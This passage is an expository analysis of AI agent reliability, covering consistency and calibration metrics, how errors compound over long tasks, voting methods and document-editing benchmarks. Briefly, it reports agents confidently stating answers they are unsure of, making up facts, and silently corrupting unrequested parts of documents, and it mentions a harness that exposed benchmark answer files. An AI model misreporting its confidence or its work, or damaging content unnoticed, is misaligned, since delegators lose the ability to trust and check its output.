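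| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The steady agent would therefore score 1. The erratic agent would score 0.36 with unlimited attempts but about 0.49 on average with five, because a few attempts often agree by chance. Princeton has corrected an earlier formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

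The action order score is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose the expense agent reads the policy, opens the ledger, opens a receipt and edits a line, and on the next run opens the ledger before the policy. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Two of the four positions differ, which means two edits, so the order scores 0.5. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, both metrics compare successful attempts only.

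Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, checks the trajectories for violations.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They leave out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

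The researchers ran the metrics on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA with short, exact answers, which an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and calculating. They also used 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, leaving out the rest because they contained errors. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. For models with the option, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the output, so the variation they found in those models came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. Agents with normal settings might vary more.

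### Small gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. In the tracker's latest averages across both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 16.7% and an overall reliability of 0.69. GPT-5.5 has 71.1% and 0.84, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent, has 80.0% and 0.85. The agent with the highest reliability, 0.87, has an accuracy of 74.6%.

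The gains were smallest on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that GPT-5.2 answered about 33% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 62.8%, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. They also found that agents chose mostly the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

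The overall score makes weak agents look better than most delegators would expect, though. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model completed only 20.5% of the airline tasks but had a reliability of 0.70. An agent that fails the same task every time counts as consistent, and the robustness metrics compare an agent only with itself. Because the score starts so high, it has little room to rise, so if a chart shows it climbing more slowly than accuracy, that is partly due to the choice of scale.

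Counting tasks gives a different impression. The figures on Princeton's *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages fit three attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks, not the five the paper describes. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts. If so, accuracy and outcome consistency together determine how many tasks had mixed results and, within a narrow range, how many the agent completed every time.

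| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks completed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 | 18 or 19 |

Outcome consistency hardly changes because a task that always fails gets the same score as one that always succeeds. Pass^3 rose from at most 12% to at least 69%, which a delegator who has to use every result would call a large improvement in dependability. The finding of small gains does hold for the narrower question of how often results are mixed. GPT-5.5 completes far more tasks than Claude 3 Haiku did, but there are still five tasks on which nobody could predict whether an attempt would succeed.

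With only 26 tasks, a difference of one or two tasks between models means little. The tracker also has no figures for the stronger agents released since May 2026, such as those built on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Whether stated confidence shows which work to check

An agent that fails unpredictably would be much easier to use if it could detect its own failures. To measure this ability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, while it still had access to the record of its work.

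Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, the researchers sort tasks into ten bands by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each band. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating successes from failures. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

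An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still not help the manager. The table shows three agents that each get 80 out of 100 ledgers right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every ledger | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 100% on every ledger | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 60% on the good ledgers, 50% on the bad | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The agent in the last row is the best choice for the manager. Its confidence figures are far too low, but it marks every bad ledger 50% and every good one 60%, so the manager can find all 20 bad ledgers without opening the others. Yet the Brier score ranks it below an agent that gives 80% every time. Because the overall reliability score uses the Brier score for predictability, a delegator who wants to know which work to check should look up discrimination separately.

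Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially well calibrated on GAIA, while Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident there. Part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy, since an agent that is always certain gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists an accuracy of 79.2% and a calibration of 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on GAIA, and 80.8% and 0.81 on the airline tasks. Its discrimination scores were 0.57 and 0.52, respectively. An agent that claimed near certainty about everything would have almost the same scores.

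GPT-5.5's confidence was more informative, with a discrimination of 0.76 on GAIA and 0.72 on the airline tasks. Suppose that 20 of 100 ledgers are bad and that the confidence scores for good and bad ledgers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If the manager checked the 20 ledgers with the lowest confidence, she would find about eight of the bad ones with a discrimination of 0.72 and about five with 0.57, compared with four in a random check of 20. Even with the higher discrimination, she would have to check about 72 of the 100 ledgers to find 18 of the 20 bad ones.

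The manager can therefore use some agents' stated confidence to decide which ledgers to open first, but not to justify leaving the others unchecked if a bad ledger would be expensive. Even the 0.72 is uncertain, because GPT-5.5 failed only 16 attempts on the airline tasks, spread over seven or eight tasks. In the paper, Rabanser and colleagues credit only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 with any useful ability to identify their own failures on this benchmark.

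Besides asking the agent, developers could estimate confidence by having a separate model read the trajectory or by training a predictor on past successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because most users can't see a model's internal signals and have no labelled failures to train on. Newer models still have the problem the study measured. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, and the model made up facts slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall.

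### The same request in other words

The manager will not word next year's instruction exactly like this year's, so success on identical repeats may overstate how dependable an agent will be. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same content. One version of a question about the Eiffel Tower's country ends with "latest census pls". In the airline tasks, the simulated customer wrote in this style throughout the conversation.

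Rewording lowered accuracy more, and more unevenly, than broken tools or changed data formats did. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy, falling from 46.7% to about 32%, while GPT-5.5 kept 91%. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 kept all of its accuracy, up from 87% for GPT-5.2. Rabanser and colleagues think rewording does less harm in the airline tasks because only a few sequences of actions make sense there. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and move further from the answer with each step.

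GPT-4o's rewriting could have caused some of the loss. The researchers told it to preserve all the information, but the only content filter they describe removes versions shorter than ten characters. GAIA accepts only exact answers, so an agent could fail because a new version had dropped the required unit or format.

The test of broken tools was also milder than it sounds, which may explain why nearly every agent did well on it. The harness made one tool call in five fail, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call itself up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) ended in an error that the agent had to handle.

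*Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper by Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), supports the concern about wording. In its experiments on three other benchmarks, small changes that preserved a task's meaning could make an agent's whole strategy break down, even when the agent had the knowledge the task required.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Some behaviour that the framework counts as unreliable may be harmless. If the expense agent matches the same receipts to the same claims, the manager has no reason to care if it opened the taxi receipts before the hotel bills. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied methods can be useful, for example in brainstorming or getting round an obstacle, and they suggest leaving out the two action metrics in such cases. Leaving them out makes little difference. GPT-5.5's consistency on the airline tasks is 0.84 with the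 action metrics and 0.83 without them, and on GAIA it is 0.61 either way.

Variation in an agent's actions can still be a useful warning. Raj and colleagues found that measuring an agent's trajectory revealed far more about its weaknesses than pass@1 did. An agent that reached the right total by a different route each time may have got there by luck on one attempt. An auditor who has to explain how the company approved its claims would also prefer a consistent method.

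The benchmarks are a more serious limitation. GAIA's hardest questions start at six steps, whereas the expense task can take 1,200. The researchers also stopped attempts after ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, so its pass^k on a year of claims could be much lower than on a single airline booking. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark. GAIA's harness originally let agents reach the answers in a file on the test machine and on websites that host copies of the benchmark, but Princeton closed these routes before producing the current figures. The tracker is therefore good evidence that reliability and accuracy can diverge, but a poor basis for predicting how often a particular agent will fail on a long office task.

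A further objection is that reliability needs no separate attention because it will follow as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it is well calibrated if it claims to be certain. The mathematics supports this objection for repeated success. If an agent's pass@1 is a, its pass^k must lie between aᵏ and a. At 80% accuracy, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17% to 80%, but at 99% accuracy it must be between 92% and 99%.

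Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from this limit on realistic tasks, and that evaluators keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Their reply is sound for work on which agents succeed 60% or 80% of the time, but measuring pass^8 separately adds little for routine work that an agent already completes 99% of the time.

However, high accuracy doesn't guarantee the other properties. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time with one wording of an instruction may do worse with another, and it may be just as confident when it fails as when it succeeds. If an agent handles each expense claim correctly 99% of the time, it will get about four of the 400 wrong. Without a useful signal of which ones, the manager would have to check nearly all of them to be sure of finding the mistakes.

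## How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent that handles each expense claim correctly 99% of the time has a 1.8% chance (0.99^400) of getting all 400 right. This calculation is the usual explanation of why agents fail at long tasks, but it rests on several premises, none of which holds exactly.

### The product rule

The argument has five premises:

1. The task consists of n steps.
2. The deliverable is acceptable only if every step is right.
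3. The agent has the same chance p of getting each step right.
4. Errors are independent, so a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another.
5. The agent never repairs a mistake.

If all five are true, the chance of success is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To succeed 99% of the time over 100 steps, it has to get 99.99% of steps right. The last column of the table uses the 1,200 steps that the expense task takes at three actions per claim.

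| Chance of getting a step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.0006% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 30% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps an agent can complete with a chance of success s is

ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the agent can now do a task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to slow when it has not.

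### A constant hazard rate

Agents can take very different numbers of steps to do the same work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) measured the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person rather than by the number of steps. He used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering.

The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of work, given that none has occurred so far. If it has a constant value λ for each minute of human work, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

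S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is ln(2)/λ. Ord calls T₅₀ the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay, because the chance of success halves with every additional T₅₀ minutes of work. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula gives the same answer whether someone describes an hour of work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks, so nobody has to decide what counts as a step.

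The half-life model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to succeed more often. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T₅₀, it succeeds at rate q on tasks of length T₅₀ × ln(q)/ln(0.5). That length is about a third of T₅₀ for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a half-life (T₅₀) of 59 minutes, so the model predicts that it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to 51 seconds.

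METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of up to 15 minutes, whereas Ord's constant hazard rate model predicts 19 minutes. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. He judged that his one-parameter curve fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter curve across six agents. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

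Ord called the results "merely suggestive". He had compared the curves by eye rather than with a formal statistical test, and he didn't know whether other kinds of task would show the same pattern. All of METR's tasks could be scored automatically, none involved other agents, and resources were plentiful. People's success rates also didn't fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes, although Ord pointed out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

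### Repaired mistakes and harmless steps

Agents repair some of their mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 and by a later model, and found that models had become much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback on whether an action had worked, or when they had to seek out the information they needed.

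If an agent makes errors at a rate e per step and repairs a share r of them in time, its effective error rate is e(1 − r). With a 1% error rate and nine in ten errors repaired, the agent completes 100 steps 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it repaired none. An agent's raw error rate is therefore a poor predictor of success on long tasks unless its repair rate is also known.

An agent can fix only the errors it notices. If its program for matching receipts crashes, an error message appears and the agent fixes the program. If the new totals don't add up, it can look for the discrepancy. But if it mistakenly applies the hotel limit to the price with tax, no error message appears. The errors left in the finished ledger will therefore tend to be the ones that gave no warning, which are also the hardest for the finance manager to find.

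Mistakes in many steps don't affect the finished work. Opening the wrong receipt does no harm if the agent then opens the right one. Suppose only the 400 decisions about claims can put errors in the ledger, and the agent gets 99.9% of them right. Its chance of producing a perfect ledger is then 67%, compared with the 30% that the product rule gives for 1,200 steps. If the manager would also accept a ledger with one wrong claim, the chance of an acceptable ledger rises to 94%.

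A few steps matter far more than the rest. An agent checking expense claims might read the travel policy only once, and misreading it would affect every hotel claim. An average error rate over 1,200 steps doesn't show this, because it gives reading the policy the same weight as opening a taxi receipt.

### Why the hazard rate may only appear to fall

If an agent were equally likely to fail at every point in a task (a constant hazard rate), the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found that it was only a sixth to a quarter of that length. Agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate predicts.

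Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is smaller, and rises if k is larger. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it has understood the task.

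The same curve can arise even if no agent's hazard rate ever falls. Suppose half of a set of tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The chance of failing in the next hour stays at 50% for each hard task and 6.7% for each easy one. But hard tasks tend to fail sooner, so easy tasks make up a growing share of those still running. The average chance of failing among the remaining tasks therefore drops from 28% in the first hour to 22% in the second, 10% in the fifth and 7% in the ninth. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

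Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths cannot show whether the hazard rate falls, stays constant or rises within each task, because all three can produce the same falling curve. Running each task more than once can help distinguish them. If the hazard rate is constant and an agent completes a one-hour task 80% of the time, two runs both succeed 64% of the time, which is also its chance of completing a single two-hour task. This equality holds however hard the task is, so it also holds on average if long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty. With a constant hazard rate, requiring two successes should therefore lower the success rate exactly as much as doubling the task length. If it lowers the rate more, the average hazard falls within tasks, and if it lowers the rate less, the average hazard rises.

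Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. A constant failure rate, or hazard, would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's own estimates, no model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range indicating a falling hazard. For all five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, the interval lay entirely in the range indicating a rising hazard.

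The evidence that the hazard rises is weaker than the evidence against assuming that it falls. In the newer release, only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches gave the same result. None of ten models did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. Runs that share a fault, such as a broken server, would also make the hazard appear to rise. Even a sound result could mean either that errors compound as an agent works or that long tasks contain harder work per minute than short ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

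### Task length and type of work

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, divided equally among programming, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and had each model attempt each task three times. They propose plotting pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, against task length, but their main results are for single attempts. The average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

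This decline is much smaller than a constant hazard rate predicts. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of the shortest tasks. The longest tasks take at least 24 times as long, so at a constant hazard rate, it would have completed at most 17% of them (0.929²⁴), but it completed 79.8%.

Khanal and colleagues conclude the opposite, that success falls faster than the product rule predicts. They assumed that tasks in the 30-minute to two-hour group were four times as long as the shortest tasks. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so they predicted that it would complete 33% (0.758⁴) of the longer ones. It completed 22%. But under the study's own time limits, the longer tasks take at least 30 minutes and the shortest take at most five, so the longer tasks are at least six times as long. The product rule then predicts at most 19% (0.758⁶), and the model did slightly better than that.

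The results by type of work explain much of the gentle decline. The table shows the average share of each task that the models completed, with more important parts weighted more heavily.

| Type of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

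Scores for programming halved, while scores for document processing barely changed. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for programming tasks of the same length. An agent can process a whole folder with one program, whereas a person has to read every page. Matching 350 easy expense claims is this kind of work, so the weeks an accountant might spend on it are a poor guide to how often an agent will fail.

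Individual models also had different strengths. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B completed 68% of web research tasks but only 12% of programming tasks, whereas GLM-4.5 Air completed 50% and 77%, respectively. A single half-life for either model would not help someone choose what to delegate.

All ten models are weaker than the best agents of late 2026, so the levels are out of date. The harness also stopped any attempt once the model had read more than a set amount of text, which probably reduced success most on the longest tasks.

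### When one mistake leads to another

Khanal and colleagues attribute the steep decline they believe they found to clustered errors. They say a confused agent stays confused, so its errors come together. But clustering alone would make the decline less steep. Suppose two agents each get an average of four claims wrong per 400-claim ledger. If the first spreads its errors at random, 1.8% of its ledgers will be perfect. If the second makes 40 errors in one ledger out of ten and none in the rest, 90% will be perfect.

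A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely, which raises the total number of errors. If a single error ruins the task, the additional errors don't change the success rate, because the task has already failed. They matter when the work could still have been acceptable after the first mistake. A ledger with one wrong claim may be usable or quick to fix, but 40 wrong claims would make it unusable and slow to fix.

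Sinha and colleagues tested how errors accumulate by giving models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the information it needed and didn't have to plan, so any error was a failure to carry out simple instructions. Except for the smallest, the models got the first step right almost every time. However, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

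Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost as accurate at turn 100 as at the start, while smaller ones did worse, apparently because the text was longer by then. When the earlier answers contained errors, all of these models made more mistakes, and larger models were no more resistant. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and attribute it to training, in which language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so earlier errors make further errors more likely.

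Self-conditioning disappeared in models trained to reason at length before answering. In this mode, the Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Most leading agents now reason this way, so this simple form of self-conditioning may mainly affect older or cheaper models.

However, agents in more realistic settings do sometimes get stuck on their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed attempts at three agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one failure, an agent shopping online kept rephrasing the same search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates, since an agent may also repeat itself simply because it has no better approach to try.

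When told to check their earlier answers, Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context window and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs, but an agent looking for duplicate taxi fares needs to see the earlier ones.

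Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

### A million steps without an error

When a long task is split into short parts that must all succeed, the parts' success rates still multiply. Khanal and colleagues suggest that splitting would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieves on the shortest. But with four short parts, the overall rate would be 0.929⁴, or 74%, which is lower than 79.8%. Splitting helps if something catches the errors in each part before the next part begins.

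*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports an error-free solution to a large version of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With the 20 disks used in the paper, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each copy received only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

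For each move, the system collected answers until one of them had three more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one reaches a lead of k votes first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. If the system accepted a move only once it led by two votes, the chance would be 35%, and with a lead of three it would be 99.9%. A model that got one move in ten wrong would have a 98% chance with a lead of eight. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length of the task adds few votes per step. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

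Voting fails if one particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a longer lead lowers that percentage further. The right answer can win without a majority, though. If it comes up in 30% of attempts and every wrong answer is different, it will tend to collect the most votes.

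Meyerson and colleagues therefore had to make sure the model didn't repeatedly make the same mistake on the same move. In a trial of 10,000 moves, which they ran twice, no move went wrong both times. But a few moves in the full puzzle were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Doing so reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (some 500 words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

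Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting helped their models only slightly. One likely reason is that every vote came from a model given the same long history, so whatever caused one wrong vote probably caused others.

The method needs steps whose answers a program can compare. Votes are easy to count in the puzzle because any two correct moves are identical, but two good expense memos will always differ, and an AI model that decides whether they amount to the same thing can be wrong. The steps also have to be small. If each copy of the model had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, almost no answer would be entirely correct, and by the researchers' formula the whole solution would cost about 23,000 times as much.

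The puzzle was also unusually easy to split. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, and a few lines of ordinary code would have solved it. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, and they leave open whether every important task can be divided this way. Much of the expense task can be divided. For example, the price of a room before tax has one answer, so several copies of a model can vote on it. But if each copy sees only one claim, voting cannot reveal that two employees submitted the same hotel bill.

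### Random and systematic failures

Voting removes an error only if the agent makes it on some attempts and not on others. Suppose the manager runs the agent on the 400 claims three times and takes the majority decision on each claim. In every run, the agent misreads the hotel limit and cuts the same thirty valid claims. It also has a random 1% chance of getting each of the other 370 claims wrong. The vote reduces the expected number of random errors from 3.7 to 0.1, but all thirty hotel claims are still wrong.

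Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around their average. An agent that always understates the rejected claims by $180 has a bias of $180 and no variance. An agent that is $180 too low half the time and $180 too high the other half has no bias, so its average squared error of 32,400 is all variance. Averaging ten runs reduces the second agent's expected squared error to 3,240 but leaves the first agent's unchanged.

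In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured what share of models' errors comes from variance. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each of many questions and programming tasks. For programming tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed, so two failed attempts counted as different if they failed different tests.

The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could by itself explain the pattern, so the study also compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter ones at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a substantially larger share of their errors was random. The cause is unclear because the study did not investigate it. Larger models made fewer errors overall. As models grew, the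 random share of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones.

When work can be repeated, averaging the results can reduce error. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions and found that the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. But they point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it cannot undo its actions. The manager can have three copies of the ledger made and compare them, but can't do the same with a payment to an employee, because each attempt sends money.

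Zhao cites a finding from METR's data that in 83% of cases, a model's runs at the same task either all succeeded or all failed. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Failures thus occur largely on particular tasks, and a retry would often fail too. This is compatible with the finding of Hägele and colleagues, because an agent can fail the same task eight times in eight different ways. Those runs would count as a consistent failure in METR's data, which record only whether a run passed, and as mostly random error in the measure that Hägele and colleagues used.

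Comparing ledgers from repeated runs can expose mistakes that vary between runs, but not a hotel limit that the agent misreads the same way every time. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the instruction between attempts, or using different models, to make shared mistakes less likely. That may help if a particular wording caused the misreading, but not if the policy itself is ambiguous and every model interprets it the same way. Someone who knows the policy could find the mistake by checking a single hotel claim, and correcting the rule would then fix all thirty.

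## Unnoticed damage in long document work

After the manager finds the misread hotel limit, the agent has to edit the ledger again, and each edit can damage lines that were already right. Suppose the agent writes a new copy with the correct amounts for all thirty hotel claims. The copy has 399 lines instead of 400 because it leaves out a $64 train ticket that nobody had questioned. It also lists a $318 flight as $381. The agent recalculates the totals from the new lines, so the memo and the ledger still agree. The manager checks the thirty hotel claims, finds them correct and approves the ledger.

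### Preservation and task completion

Preservation means that everything the delegator did not ask the agent to change stays correct. Completing the task means making the requested change and any other changes that follow from it. The agent in the example completed the task but failed at preservation. An agent that returned the old ledger untouched would have met the preservation requirement without completing the task.

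Preserving a document still means making every change the task requires. The ledger's total, for example, has to change when the thirty claims come back. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a workbook that lists California's electricity use for a month as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours when the source records give 20,075,477. The agent has to correct the workbook, a chart in the meeting slides and the conclusions drawn from it, but leave the source records and the figures for other states unchanged. Wu and Wu call it under-editing if the agent corrects only the workbook, and over-editing if it also rewrites the source records.

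A file can also lose something that isn't visible on the page. In one of their cases, an agent reportedly produced the right average but replaced the formula with a fixed number, which will be wrong when the data change. In another, the agent moved a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but dropped the condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules. *DocOps* (2026), another benchmark of document work, uses the term "destructive editing" for edits that succeed locally but break things such as formulas, styles or protected content.

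A grader can detect this damage only by comparing the new file with the old one, and partial credit can hide it. Wu and Wu tested their checks on 50 files that each contained the correct edit plus one unrelated change. The checks rejected all 50, but the files still averaged 90 out of 100 in partial credit. *WordInferBench* (2026), which tests edits to Word documents, avoids this problem by scoring the requested change and the preservation of other content separately. A document passes the preservation check only if none of the other content the check examines has changed.

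### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage

These benchmarks test one request at a time, but a working document goes through many. In April 2026, Laban and colleagues published DELEGATE-52, which measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. Its 310 work environments cover 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 3,500 words), usually five to ten editing tasks, and some irrelevant documents on the same subject.

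Every editing task comes with a second instruction that reverses it. A perfect model that followed both instructions would end up with the original document, so nobody has to write out the correct result of each edit. One environment uses the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, and the test runs as follows:

1. The model receives the ledger, along with distractors such as the organisation's expense policy, and an instruction to split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. This is the forward pass.
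2. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model receives the separate files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. This is the backward pass.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original and gives it a score from 0 to 100%.
4. The merged ledger, with any errors it now contains, becomes the starting point for another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back.
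5. After ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, the program compares the final ledger with the original.

If the ledger has 100 entries and the model omits two of them when splitting it into category files, even a flawless merge produces a ledger with only 98. The missing entries can't be recovered, because the model doesn't have access to the original in later sessions. If the model garbles three amounts during the currency conversion, those errors will normally carry over into every later version.

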